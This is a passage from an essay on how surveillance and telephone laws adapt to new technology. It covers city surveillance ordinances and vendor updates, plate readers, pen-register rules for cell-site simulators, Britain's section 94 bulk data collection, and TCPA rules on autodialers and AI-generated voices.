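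San Francisco's ordinance uses almost the same words as San Diego's. Under the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 284-24* (2024), a department needs the board's approval before using new or existing technology for a purpose, in a manner or in a location "not specified" in an approved policy. The December 2024 amendments kept this requirement but removed much of the information that would show when it applied. Departments used to report every year on the products and services they had acquired that were not already in their policies, with manufacturers and model numbers. The amendments deleted that item and made the reports due every two years. They also removed a 180-day deadline for submitting policies on older technology, which departments may keep using until the board acts. In exchange, a city technology committee must publish a list every six months of the technology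 still waiting for a policy.

The rule for San Francisco's police is weaker still. The Administrative Code lets them acquire and use a technology for up to a year before they submit a policy, and then keep using it unless the Board of Supervisors votes against it. Other departments need the board's approval first, and that requirement works in practice. In 2026 the Department of Public Works went back to the board with amended policies for its drones and for cameras that read the number plates of people who dump rubbish illegally. The board approved them in *Ordinance No. 101-26* (2026).

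### Anchorage's attempt to cover updates

In a case similar to the streetlights affair, traffic engineers in Anchorage, Alaska, installed roughly 280 cameras at intersections over several years to watch congestion and check signals. In February 2025 the engineers and the police signed a memorandum that gave officers direct access to the cameras, without a vote by the Assembly, the city's legislature. That September the Assembly approved a five-year contract with Axon Enterprise, a police equipment company, for about $11.8 million. According to Alaska News' *Mayor's substitute would keep Anchorage license plate readers* (2026), the contract covered Tasers, interview-room equipment, plate readers, drones, and a crime center that could take 750 more camera streams.

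Three Assembly members responded in August 2026 with the Anchorage Assembly's *AO No. 2026-108* (2026). Its recitals note that the Axon papers had listed plate readers, drone detection and two unspecified tools at no additional cost. A rule that applies only above a certain price would not cover any of them, so the proposal required approval for any acquisition or material expansion, "regardless of dollar value", and for free trials, demonstrations and contract renewals.

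Its clause on vendors went further than anything in San Diego or San Francisco. Without the Assembly's approval, no agency could enable, or "permit to remain enabled", any vendor-provided feature, update or default configuration that would materially expand surveillance capability. The clause's examples included appearance search, tracking across cameras and "other automated analysis". An agency that learned of such a feature would have to disable it where technically possible and tell the Assembly within ten days. The words "permit to remain enabled" matter most because they would put an agency in breach for leaving a function on, even if the supplier had switched it on.

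The proposal had its own weakness, because its definition of surveillance technology excluded "evidence-processing tools used only for case-specific investigations", and police could describe much video analytics that way. In *Assembly Memorandum No. AM 554-2026*, McCormick, Scout and Volland (2026) wrote that the aim was to ensure that the Assembly, "not vendors", controls what the city's surveillance can do.

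The Assembly instead passed a substitute backed by the mayor, by 11 votes to 1, on 4 November 2026. Alaska News' *Anchorage passes surveillance rules, rejects new limits on plate reader searches* (2026) reports that any contract that would materially expand surveillance capability now needs the Assembly's approval. This requirement resembles San Diego's contract clause and leaves the same doubt about updates under existing contracts. The detailed rules remain in police policy, which the chief can change after telling the Assembly. *Anchorage Police Surveillance Tools Get New Oversight Under City Ordinance* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the ordinance also adds reporting duties for AI programs, drones and plate readers.

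| City | What triggers a new step | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| **San Diego** | A purpose, manner or location outside the approved policy, or a contract that expands capabilities | A council vote. Other updates go into the annual report. |
| **New York** (as passed in 2020) | An enhancement, or an undisclosed purpose or manner of use | Police publish an addendum. |
| **San Francisco** | A purpose, manner or location outside the approved policy | A board vote, but police may start a year before submitting a policy. |
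| **Anchorage** (August 2026 proposal) | Any acquisition, vendor feature or update that materially expands capability | An Assembly vote, with the feature disabled where possible until then. |
| **Anchorage** (as adopted) | A contract that materially expands capability | An Assembly vote. |

### Number-plate readers that do more than read plates

A number-plate reader photographs passing vehicles, converts each plate into text, and stores the text with the time and place. Software checks the plate against a list of wanted vehicles, and officers can search the stored records later. Many American police forces subscribe to networks run by companies such as Flock Safety, which supplies the cameras and keeps improving the software behind them. Forces have gained several functions this way:

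- **Vehicle description.** The San Diego Police Department (2024) explains that machine learning lets its streetlight readers find vehicles by type, make, colour and unique features, even when the plate is dirty, covered or missing.
- **Free-text search.** Flock lets officers type a description in ordinary words, such as a white van with a ladder on its roof, and returns matching pictures.
- **Other cameras.** A Flock product quoted in Berkeley's papers brings live video from public and private cameras into the same system.
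- **Audio detection.** Flock also sells microphones that listen for gunshots, and in 2025 it advertised that they could detect people in distress.
- **Face matching.** Charles (2026), in *AI Surveillance Company Pitches Law Enforcement on Adding Facial Recognition*, reports that another company, VIDIZMO, is offering facial recognition for use with Flock cameras.

California's 2015 plate-reader statute defines a plate-recognition system as a searchable database produced by cameras combined with algorithms that "read and convert images of registration plates" into computer-readable data. Operators must secure the data, publish a usage and privacy policy and keep records of who looks at the data. A public agency may generally share it only with other public agencies. These duties apply to information collected through the system, which includes more than plate numbers. But the definition still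 depends on reading plates, so it covers some of the new functions more clearly than others.

| Function | Does the 2015 definition cover it? |
|---|---|
| Description of a vehicle whose plate the system also reads | Probably, because the system collected the description along with the plate. |
| Description of a vehicle without a plate | Doubtful. The camera belongs to a plate-reading system, but there was no plate to convert. |
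| A camera that only describes vehicles | No, because nothing reads a plate. |
| Free-text search | Yes for pictures from plate readers, no for footage from ordinary cameras. |
| Gunshot or distress detection | No. |
| Face matching by another company | The sharing limits may cover the plate readers' pictures, but the definition does not cover the matching software. |

In the third row, the most awkward case, an agency could follow a distinctive car around a city by its colour, dents and stickers and owe none of the statute's duties, because its cameras never converted a plate image into data. The effect on the driver may be much the same as being tracked by plate. Legislators in 2015 defined the device by the method it then used to track cars, and the supplier has since found another.

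A Californian agency must allow public comment at a meeting before it starts a plate-reader programme, but the statute does not require another meeting when the programme gains free-text search, even though that function falls within the statute's definition. Any such requirement would have to come from the city's own ordinance, if it has one.

The Anchorage proposal dealt with the gap by adding a sentence to its definition of a plate reader, which covered any system that "enables the search of vehicles by characteristics other than license plate number". Its protected data included decals, damage, cargo and attached equipment. Microphones would have come under its general definition of surveillance technology, which included audio. A broad rule with detailed rules for known devices beneath it leaves fewer gaps than a statute about one device, but it gives a council more to review, as San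 Diego found.

Judges may eventually fill some of the gap. During the Anchorage debate, Assembly member Daniel Volland cited *U.S. v. Kyle*, a ruling from the fall of 2026. In it, a federal judge in Oklahoma held that a deputy violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, by searching about a month of stored plate records from several states without a warrant. The judge reasoned that a long record of a car's movements differs from a glimpse of it on the road. That reasoning would also apply to a record that tracks a car by its colour and dents. But the municipal attorney, Eva Gardner, called the ruling an outlier from a trial court and said most courts have found that using plate readers is not a search.

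### The case for police and vendors

Gardner also gave the usual defence of plate readers, that they capture only what an officer on patrol could already see, just faster. This is persuasive for a live alert about a stolen car but less so for a search of stored records, since an officer on patrol cannot see past traffic. Sean Case, Anchorage's police chief, relied more on safeguards. The department's readers are only on patrol cars, keep data for 14 days and are not part of a shared network, and the department knows who searches the data. These limits address many of the complaints about larger networks, but Anchorage's Assembly declined to write the 14-day limit into the city code.

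Another Assembly member, Erin Baldwin Day, thought it made no sense to require a warrant before a plate search, because police use those searches to gather the evidence they need for a warrant. Volland's amendment, which would also have allowed searches with probable cause or in an emergency, failed by 5 votes to 7.

Thieves can remove or cover plates, so vehicle description can help police find cars that a plate-only tool might miss. Vendors can also fairly argue that councils should want updates, because some fix security faults or reduce misreadings. Requiring a vote on every update would delay those improvements, which is why the Anchorage proposal and San Diego's contract clause apply only when capability expands. In practice, the police department or the vendor makes the first judgement about what counts as an expansion.

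Police also argue that a capability does no harm while it is switched off. According to Wood, the Dallas police said in August 2026 that they did not plan to use the facial recognition in their new cameras, which can also detect crowds. The department deserves credit for disclosing the function, and refusing every camera with a dormant function would rule out many ordinary products. But a statement about present plans does not bind the next police chief, and outsiders cannot easily check that the function is off. Even explicit instructions did not keep BriefCam's facial recognition out of one French investigation.

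The Anchorage proposal would have turned such a pledge into a duty. An agency that bought a technology with a capability it did not intend to use would have had to disclose the capability, disable it where possible, certify each year that it was still unused, and get the Assembly's approval before switching it on. Tempe, Arizona, tried to exclude plate reading when it bought its cameras. In September 2026 its council approved a $7 million contract with Axon for patrol-car cameras specified as not reading plates (The State Press, *Tempe approves Axon contract to include non-ALPR cameras in police vehicles*, 2026). A specification is firmer than a plan, because changing it should require a new agreement. But if the two versions of the camera differ only in a software licence, the new agreement could be a small one.

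A police department could keep a pledge to leave a camera's own facial recognition off and still use another supplier's software to match faces in pictures it already has. VIDIZMO's offer does not depend on Flock building face matching into its cameras.

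## Telecoms powers that came to cover phone trackers and bulk data

American councils debated in public what their cameras might do next, but phone trackers came into use with far less public notice, under sealed court orders. British ministers used secret directions to telecoms companies to obtain telephone and internet records in bulk. Officials in both countries relied on laws from the 1980s, when nearly every call went over a landline.

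### The pen register law

A pen register was originally a device that police attached to a telephone line to record the numbers dialled from it. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that callers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in those numbers, so the Fourth Amendment did not require a warrant. Congress added some protection in 1986 with a statute that is now in the U.S. Code's *Pen Registers and Trap and Trace Devices* (2024). It makes it a crime to use a pen register, or a "trap and trace device" that identifies the source of incoming calls, without a court order.

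To get the order, a government lawyer certifies that the information is likely to be relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation, and the court "shall" then issue the order for up to 60 days. The judge does not weigh the evidence, whereas a search warrant requires probable cause. The statute therefore protects people by requiring police to get an order for any device that meets the definition, but it also empowers police by making that order easy to get.

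Congress rewrote the definition in the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, after the attacks of 11 September. The FBI (2013) released slides that show the old and new wording side by side.

| | 1986 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| **What collects the information** | "a device" | "a device or process" |
| **What it collects** | "impulses which identify the numbers dialed or otherwise transmitted" | "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information" |
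| **Where it collects it** | "the telephone line to which such device is attached" | "an instrument or facility" that transmits a communication |
| **Contents of communications** | Not mentioned in the definition | Expressly excluded |

A House committee explained that software now did much of the work of physical devices, so the definition had to include an intangible "process". The committee wanted the same rule for all communications media, including email and internet traffic.

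### Phone trackers before and after 2001

A cell-site simulator imitates a phone mast. Many people call it a Stingray, after a model that Harris Corporation trademarked in 2003. *Department of Justice Policy Guidance* describes how it works. Nearby phones treat the simulator as the most attractive mast and send it their identifying numbers. If agents know the identifying number of a suspect's phone, the simulator picks out that phone and shows the strength and direction of its signal. Otherwise, they can run it in several places the suspect goes and look for the number that keeps appearing. Both methods begin by collecting identifiers from bystanders' phones. Some simulators can also intercept conversations, and the department requires its agents to disable that function.

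According to The Intercept, the US government has used phone trackers since at least the mid-1990s. The 1986 definition barely covered them. According to a 2005 Justice Department manual for prosecutors, one of the department's offices concluded in 1994 that agents needed no legal process to use phone trackers, as long as they did not capture dialled numbers or other information that pen registers traditionally collected.

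A federal magistrate judge in California went further the next year. Narcotics officers wanted to use a "digital analyzer" that would display a phone's identifiers and the numbers it called. Edwards (1995), in *Matter of Application of US*, held that they needed no court order, because the officers would carry the analyzer and could not attach it to a telephone line, and courts must read a criminal prohibition narrowly. Prosecutors had asked for an order as a precaution, but Edwards refused to sign their draft because it would have let officers analyse any number of phones without leaving a record. Edwards suggested that the officers keep a log of every phone they analysed.

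The 1986 definition covered only devices "attached" to a telephone line, so police using newer devices that needed no attachment had fewer duties. The 2001 amendment reversed this. In its manual, the Justice Department concluded that the identifying signals between a phone and a mast were "signaling information", and that the safest way for agents to collect them with their own equipment was to get a pen register order.

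That conclusion let agents avoid another limit. In 1994 Congress had barred carriers from disclosing a subscriber's physical location based solely on a pen register order. The bar's text applies only to carriers, and the department read it that way. Agents with a pen register order could therefore use a simulator to locate a phone, even though the carrier could not have disclosed its location under that order alone.

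Congress deliberately chose open-ended wording, but the committee passages the department quoted refer to phone numbers, handset serial numbers, email accounts and internet addresses, and do not mention equipment that imitates a phone mast. The department called the legislative history "scant".

### What judges were told

Judges could not examine the argument until they knew agents were making it. Applications were sealed, and a magistrate judge usually reviewed them with no opposing lawyer. TechYes' *Stingray phone location tracker used without warrant federal agents* describes 2011 emails in which a federal prosecutors' office passed on the "collective concerns" of magistrate judges who had discovered the practice.

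In 2012 a drug agent in Texas applied for a pen register order to find a suspect's new phone number by running a Stingray wherever the suspect was likely to be. Owsley (2012) refused the application in *In re the United States for an Order Authorizing the Installation*. The prosecutor had used a standard form, approved by the Justice Department, that did not explain the technology. At the hearing, neither the prosecutor nor the agent seemed to understand it well. They could not say specifically how long they would run the equipment or what they would do with innocent people's numbers. The prosecutor promised to send supporting case law the next day but never did.

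Owsley also relied on the statute's text, which requires an order to name the suspect and the subscriber "if known" but does not attach those words to the phone's number or other identifier. A court therefore needs an identifier before it can issue an order, and the agent wanted to use the order to find one. The government could have answered that Congress in 2001 had asked for the "attributes of the communications", a looser phrase that might cover all signals from phones near the suspect, but it offered no authority for that reading.

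In an earlier Texas case, in 2005, Judge Stephen Smith held that police could not use a pen register order to get a phone's live location from its carrier, even with a second order for subscriber records, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Application for Pen Register and Trap/Trace Device*. Police had to show probable cause, as they would for a tracking device.

Outsiders learned about the government's use of cell-site simulators mostly through litigation. Daniel Rigmaiden, a fraud defendant, pressed the government for details of how agents had located a laptop's mobile data card, and the government accepted for the purposes of the case that the operation was a Fourth Amendment search. EPIC's *New Justice Department Policy Requires Warrants for Cell-Site Simulators* (2015) reports that records the privacy group obtained in a lawsuit showed the FBI using simulators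 without warrants and supplying them to other agencies. In a late 2014 letter reproduced in MuckRock's *FBI new StingRay policy*, two senators wrote that their staff had learned in a briefing that the FBI had recently begun to seek warrants, with potentially broad exceptions.

### The 2015 policy

The Justice Department (2015) announced on 3 September that its agents must now obtain a search warrant before using a cell-site simulator. They still need a pen register order, or a warrant that contains the same information, because the pen register statute still covers the device. Agents don't need a warrant in emergencies or in a small class of exceptional cases that senior officials must approve, but they must still comply with the pen register statute.

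The policy also addresses some of Owsley's questions. Applications must describe the technique in general terms, state that it may disrupt phone service nearby, and explain how agents will delete bystanders' data. When agents are looking for a known phone, they must delete all data as soon as they find the phone, and at least once a day. When they are trying to identify an unknown phone, they may keep the data for up to 30 days. The department also asks its agencies to review the policy periodically in light of "significant advances in technological capabilities", which is a mild re-approval trigger.

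These rules bind the department's own agents, including when they help local police, but not a state force that uses its own equipment. Under a footnote, nobody can enforce them in court. The department also maintained that its earlier practice had been appropriate, and it did not concede that the 2001 definition gave it insufficient authority. A later attorney general could therefore go back to relying on that definition, as far as court rulings by then allowed.

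### Rulings and purchases since 2015

Courts have since set a firmer rule. In 2016 a Maryland appeal court held that a state pen register order did not justify Baltimore police in tracking a suspect with a cell-site simulator. IBTimes UK's *Warrantless phone tracking violates Fourth Amendment, Federal appeals court rules* describes a 2017 decision in which the District of Columbia's highest local court reversed a conviction because police had used a simulator without a warrant. Neither court needed to deny that a simulator collects "signaling information", because a device can meet that statutory definition and still carry out a search that the constitution forbids without a warrant.

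The Supreme Court has not ruled on simulators, but it has undermined the theory behind the 1994 advice. *Every Phone Leaves a Trail* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes the two main rulings. In *Carpenter* (2018), the Court held that collecting seven days of a person's location records from a phone company was a search. On 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie*, it extended this to geofence warrants, which require a company to identify the phones that were in a given area at a given time. The vote was 6 to 3, and the justices left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court finds geofence warrants constitute a search under Fourth Amendment*. Both cases concerned records that companies held. A simulator takes the information straight from the phone, which makes it harder for the government to argue that the user had already handed it over.

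Police now mostly ask for warrants, but judges have found that a warrant still cannot name a phone that the police are trying to identify. Edwards and Owsley met the same problem under the pen register law in 1995 and 2012. In June 2026 federal agents in Ohio asked to run a cell-site simulator around Akron for 30 days to identify a suspect's phone. A magistrate judge refused because the request would have given agents access to information about thousands of people, as This Week in Security's *U.S. judge denied feds a month-long warrant to snoop on the phones* (2026) reports. Mealey's *Magistrate Judge Denies Warrant For Canvassing Cell-Site Simulator* (2026) adds that the judge found the warrant overbroad and its description of the target not particular enough.

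On 5 August 2026, District Judge Carlton Reeves of Mississippi went further still and held that no warrant for a tower dump could satisfy the Fourth Amendment, according to Arnold & Porter's *Signal Lost* (2026). In a tower dump, a carrier hands over records of every phone that connected to a mast during a set period. Other district judges need not follow the decision. If they did, it would be hard to defend using a simulator to identify an unknown phone, though a search for one known phone would be easier to distinguish from a tower dump.

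A ruling against a technique does not always help the defendant, because under the good-faith exception a court may still admit evidence if officers reasonably relied on a warrant that turns out to be defective. Daigle Law Group's *A Ping Too Far* (2026) identifies this exception as one issue in *United States v. Thorne* (2026), in which the federal appeals court in Washington dealt with phone location requests and a cell-site simulator.

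Agencies meanwhile keep buying the equipment. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal immigration police, ordered vehicles with simulators in 2025 under a contract worth about $825,000. In a Utah case that year, agents asked a court for permission to use a simulator because location data from an earlier warrant had placed a wanted man only within about 30 blocks. Texas Policy Research's *When Surveillance Outpaces the Constitution* reports that the Texas state police spent about $4.5 million on four Chevrolet Tahoes carrying Falconet simulators from the Israeli company Cognyte. The group, which favours limited government, accepts that the equipment could find kidnap victims and violent fugitives. It wants a law that regulates the government's power instead of particular devices, because device-specific laws soon go out of date.

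### Section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984

The British text was much more open and did not mention data. Section 94 let a minister give a telecoms company directions "of a general character", or order it to do a particular thing, if this appeared necessary for national security or foreign relations. The company had to comply. Ministers were supposed to lay directions before Parliament, but could withhold any they thought would harm national security if disclosed. They could also forbid the company to reveal a direction.

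In *Privacy International v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2016), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence agencies, considered what Parliament could have had in mind in 1984. Britain's first commercial mobile call was made on 1 January 1985, and the first dial-up internet service began in 1992. In 1984, telephone companies held subscriber details and the call records they needed for bills. The tribunal thought that MI5, the domestic security service, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, would have wanted ex-directory numbers and the call records of suspected spies and terrorists.

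Foreign secretaries first used the section to get bulk communications data for GCHQ in 1998, and regularly from 2001. Home secretaries did the same for MI5 from 2005. Communications data covers the who, when, where and how of a call or internet connection, but not its content. By then it could include the location of a mobile phone. The directions required regular feeds. Most of the people in the data were of no interest to the agencies. MI5 generally kept its data for a year. GCHQ merged its feeds with intercepted data, and about 5% of its original intelligence reports were based wholly or partly on the feeds.

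| Period | Parliament | Judges and commissioners | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1984: enactment** | Approved the wording | Had no part in approving directions | Could read the section |
| **1998 to 2014: bulk collection** | Was not told, even when it amended section 94 in 2003. Its Intelligence and Security Committee learned before other members did. | One commissioner discussed the practice with the Home Office in 2004. Commissioners reviewed parts of it from 2006. | Knew nothing of this use |
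| **2015: disclosure** | Learned in November, with the draft Investigatory Powers Bill | The tribunal already had a claim about section 94 before it, from September | Learned in November and could read the agencies' handling rules |

The campaign group Privacy International brought the claim. In 2013, two of its staff, Hosein and Wilson Palow, had argued in *Modern Safeguards for Modern Surveillance* that governments were adopting new surveillance techniques without new laws, leaving courts to apply frameworks from the 1980s and 1990s.

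### The tribunal's two answers

The tribunal first held that section 94 covered bulk collection under ordinary domestic law. A minister could already issue a warrant to tap a telephone in 1984, so the judges saw no reason to exclude the lesser intrusion of taking records. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a bulk feed affects almost everyone on a network, not only the people who use one line.

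Privacy International also argued that Parliament had replaced the old section 94 power. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 set out a detailed scheme for obtaining communications data, under which notices expired after a month unless renewed, whereas section 94 directions had no time limit. The group cited a case about baby walkers, in which judges had refused to let a council use general powers to get round specific safety rules. The tribunal held that the case did not apply, because the 2000 Act expressly preserved other powers to obtain information and because section 94 was limited to two purposes and to the telecoms sector. The agencies therefore had two lawful routes to the same kind of data, and section 94 required much less procedure.

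The second question was whether the collection had been "in accordance with the law" under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a requirement that includes foreseeability. The government argued that the public knew GCHQ and MI5 acquired communications data by other means, and that section 94 was plainly wide enough to cover the collection. The tribunal had accepted a similar argument about computer hacking, but in that case a published code had covered interference with property, and nothing comparable existed for bulk data. The judges found it hard to conclude that the public could have foreseen a practice that successive governments had not explained to Parliament, despite several opportunities to do so when the relevant laws were being amended.

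Oversight had also been inadequate. One commissioner had checked only how MI5 authorized access to the data, not whether a minister should have given the direction. The tribunal held that the section 94 regime breached Article 8 until November 2015, and that a separate regime for bulk personal datasets did so until March 2015. These datasets include passport, travel and financial records, and the agencies had acquired them under their general powers to obtain information. The judges rejected an official's earlier view that privacy was not at stake until somebody looked at the data.

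The judges accepted that some rules may stay secret if the published material shows the scope of officials' discretion, and that people need not be able to foresee when the state will watch them. On that approach, the agencies could carry on collecting after November 2015 because they had published their handling rules and commissioners were supervising them properly. The law's wording and the collection had stayed much the same, but outsiders now knew more about them.

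David Anderson, then the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, concluded in August 2016 that the operational case for both kinds of bulk data was proven. An MI5 witness told the tribunal that officers needed the full datasets to find the few relevant records, and that electronic searching reduced the intrusion because no human saw records that did not match. Germany's Constitutional Court later treated automated analysis of police records as an intrusion in itself.

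### The European ruling and the replacement

The tribunal had put off the questions of European Union law, and in September 2017 it referred them to the European Court of Justice (EU Law Analysis, 2017). Before that court ruled, the tribunal decided the human-rights complaint in Privacy International's favour in September 2018.

On 6 October 2020, the European Court of Justice rejected the British government's argument that national security was a matter for member states alone. It held that an order making telecoms companies hand over data involves processing by those companies, which EU privacy law regulates. The law did not allow "general and indiscriminate" transmission of traffic and location data to intelligence agencies, even for national security. Publishing the rules could not make such transmission lawful, because the Court objected to its scale. In French and Belgian cases decided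 the same day, the Court allowed states facing a serious and genuine threat to order companies to retain data in bulk temporarily and analyse it automatically, subject to independent review.

Britain had left the EU by then but still had to follow EU law until the end of the year. In 2021 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal declared section 94 incompatible with EU law. The tribunal closed the proceedings in March 2024, almost nine years after they began, with an order in *Privacy International v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2024).

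Parliament had already written a replacement, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The Act explicitly provides for acquiring communications data in bulk, and an agency that wants to do so must now obtain a bulk acquisition warrant. A minister must consider the warrant necessary and proportionate, a judicial commissioner must approve that decision, and the warrant lasts six months unless renewed. A separate part of the Act requires warrants for bulk personal datasets. Ministers can still issue notices requiring telecoms companies to take steps for national security, but a judicial commissioner must approve each notice, and ministers may not use one mainly to obtain something that needs a warrant. The new power is still broad, but an agency can no longer use a general clause to collect data in bulk without telling anybody outside government.

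### Lighter rules for some datasets

The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 relaxed the rules for bulk personal datasets in which people have a "low or no" reasonable expectation of privacy. To decide whether a dataset qualifies, an agency must consider factors such as the nature of the data, how far people have made it public themselves, and how widely others know about it and use it. The Home Office gave news articles, academic papers and official records as examples. The head of the agency can authorize these datasets for 12 months without a minister's warrant. A judicial commissioner must normally approve the authorization, but can approve a whole category in advance, which lets the agency add datasets of that kind without a new approval for each.

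Machine learning was a large part of the argument. Developers train models on large collections of text, images or records, many of which contain personal details. The agencies complained that the 2016 Act made them seek a ministerial warrant for material that a university or company could download without one. Anderson, who reviewed the Act again in 2023, accepted that the rules were limiting the agencies' ability to train and test models, and supported a lighter regime. The complaint was reasonable for an online encyclopedia, because a warrant does little for the privacy of the people who appear in it.

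Privacy groups objected to the test. People post photographs and opinions for friends or a passing audience, and may not expect an intelligence agency to collect them. The test also applies to each dataset when the agency acquires it, but much of the intrusion comes later. In the section 94 case, the agencies told the tribunal that individual datasets might be innocuous, but that combining them added intelligence value and could increase the intrusion. An agency could use public text to train a model to translate Russian, which would reveal little about anyone, or use public photographs to develop a tool for recognizing faces. The words "low or no reasonable expectation of privacy" do not distinguish between the two uses.

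Parliament debated these rules in public, but it had no chance to debate bulk collection under section 94. The Act also requires ministers to report each year to the Intelligence and Security Committee on the categories in use. People whose data is in the datasets will generally not learn which datasets the agencies hold.

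## Telephone privacy statutes applied to autodialers, AI voices and AI call analysis

Some telephone laws protect people from unwanted callers and eavesdroppers, whereas the pen register law and section 94 helped governments collect telephone data. The federal Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 has one rule that depends on the equipment that dials the number and another that depends on the voice that speaks when somebody answers. The equipment rule now covers very few callers, but the voice rule covers AI systems that did not exist in 1991.

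The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act bars businesses from calling a mobile phone with an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer, except in an emergency or with the consent of the person called. It defines an autodialer as equipment with "the capacity" to store or produce the phone numbers it will call, "using a random or sequential number generator", and then to dial them. According to *Unplanned Obsolescence*, a Michigan Law Review note, people can claim $500 for each unlawful call, or three times as much if the violation was wilful, with no upper limit. Unlawfully calling 100,000 phones once each could therefore cost the caller $50 million.

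### Phones that could become autodialers

By 2015 most business calls came from software, and a supplier could add or remove a number generator with an update. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, ruled that year that equipment was an autodialer if it had the "potential" capacity to store or produce numbers and dial them, even if it lacked the "present capacity" to do so. *FCC's TCPA Order Offers Little Clarity or Relief* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2015) quotes the FCC as saying that capacity includes a system's "potential functionalities" as well as its current configuration.

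There was a sensible argument for the FCC's reading. If only present functions counted, a company could avoid the Act by not installing the number generator until it wanted one. Anchorage's Assembly members worried similarly about dormant functions in police equipment. But the FCC's reading applied to everybody's telephone, not just the limited number of devices a police department owns.

In *ACA International v. FCC* (2018), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the FCC's reading. Any smartphone can gain autodialing functions once its owner downloads an app, so the FCC's reading made every smartphone an autodialer already. Under that reading, someone who texted an invitation to a new acquaintance without prior consent could owe $500. The judges did not believe Congress had meant to put most of the population in that position.

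### *Facebook v. Duguid*

The Supreme Court settled the rest of the definition in a case about the text messages Facebook sent to users when somebody logged in to their accounts from a new device. Noah Duguid received these alerts although he had never had a Facebook account, and he could not get them to stop. He sued, arguing that Facebook's system stored telephone numbers and dialled them automatically. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, agreed that this was enough to make the system an autodialer.

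The parties in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021) disagreed about the effect of the comma before "using a random or sequential number generator". Duguid argued that the phrase applied only to producing numbers, so a system that dialled from a stored list also qualified as an autodialer. Facebook argued that it applied to storing numbers as well. All nine justices ruled for Facebook. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who wrote the opinion, thought Facebook's reading was more natural and closer to what had worried Congress, which was machines that rang emergency lines at random or tied up every consecutively numbered line at one business. Duguid's reading would also have covered virtually all modern mobile phones, the same problem that had led a court to reject the FCC's interpretation.

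Duguid had warned that number generators were a "senescent technology", soon to be out of date, and that Facebook's reading would leave the Act with little to regulate. Sotomayor replied that this might be true, but that the Court could not rewrite the Act to update it. Most modern diallers work through a list of customers or sales leads, so they now fall outside the definition. Shanor's *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban* describes random and sequential generation as a marketing technique that is becoming obsolete. Some plaintiffs then argued that a dialler met the definition if it used a generator to choose the order in which it called the numbers on a list. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in *Borden v. eFinancial* (2022), holding that the generator must produce telephone numbers.

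### Calls in which nobody is speaking

The same Act restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" but does not define the phrase. In November 2023 the FCC asked the public how AI might affect unwanted calls. Two months later, New Hampshire voters received a call that sounded like President Biden telling them not to vote in the state's primary. The FCC issued a ruling on 2 February 2024, eleven weeks after opening its inquiry and without new legislation.

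The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) treats voices that software clones or generates as artificial "because a person is not speaking them". A company that uses one needs the prior consent of the person it calls, in writing if the call is telemarketing, and must identify itself at the start. No commenters on the question opposed this conclusion. The FCC also refused to exempt systems that "provide the equivalent of a live agent". It had reached a similar conclusion in 2020 about soundboards, which let a human operator hold a conversation by choosing recorded clips to play.

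Congress defined an autodialer by its use of a random or sequential number generator, which callers no longer need. Its restriction on artificial or prerecorded voices depends instead on whether a human is speaking to the person who answers, so it covers both a recording and an AI voice that generates each sentence. A company that dials 10,000 numbers from a stored list and has human agents do the talking is not using an autodialer. If it replaces the agents with AI voices, it needs consent, even though the list and the dialling software have not changed.

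An AI system that writes persuasive text messages and sends them to a stored list falls outside both the autodialer definition and the voice rule, because it uses neither a number generator nor a voice. The voice rule covers useful calls as well as fraudulent ones. The FCC accepted that not all AI calls are deceptive or annoying but said that people could choose whether to receive them. In August 2024 it proposed defining AI-generated calls separately and requiring their disclosure, and asked how to protect positive uses (FCC, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls*). A person who has lost their speech and makes calls with a synthetic voice is the obvious case for an exemption.

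### Judges no longer have to follow the FCC

When the FCC issued the AI voice ruling, district courts in much of the country had to accept it. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025) lists seven federal appeals courts that had held the FCC's interpretations of the Act binding on district courts. The Supreme Court overturned that rule on 20 June 2025 in a case about another ageing definition, "telephone facsimile machine". McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates had sued McKesson over unwanted faxes, and the FCC had decided that online fax services did not meet the definition.

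The Court held 6 to 3 that district judges must interpret the Act for themselves, giving the FCC's view "appropriate respect" (SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation* (2025)). Justice Elena Kagan dissented, writing that parties who could have challenged an agency's decision when it was issued, but did not, should not be able to contest it later in a district court (Telecompetitor's *Supreme Court Weakens Influence of FCC on Lower Courts*).

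The FCC's AI voice ruling is now persuasive rather than binding, so any company sued over an AI call can ask a judge to reject it. The company would be arguing against the ordinary meaning of "artificial". Before the FCC ruled, the Ninth Circuit had described an artificial voice in *Trim v. Reward Zone* (2023) as including one "originated by artificial intelligence". A company has a better argument for calls to home landlines, where the Act covers only an artificial voice used "to deliver a message". It could say that an AI system that answers questions is conversing, not delivering a message. The clause on mobile phones does not contain the words "to deliver a message".

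The FCC had long treated text messages as calls, but district judges are no longer bound by its interpretation and have disagreed on the question. In July 2025 a federal judge in Illinois held in *Jones v. Blackstone Medical Services* that a text was not a "telephone call" under the Act's do-not-call provisions. The same month, a federal judge in Oregon held the opposite in *Wilson v. Skopos Financial*. The phrase dates from 1991, before people sent text messages.

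### California's wiretap law and the company in the middle

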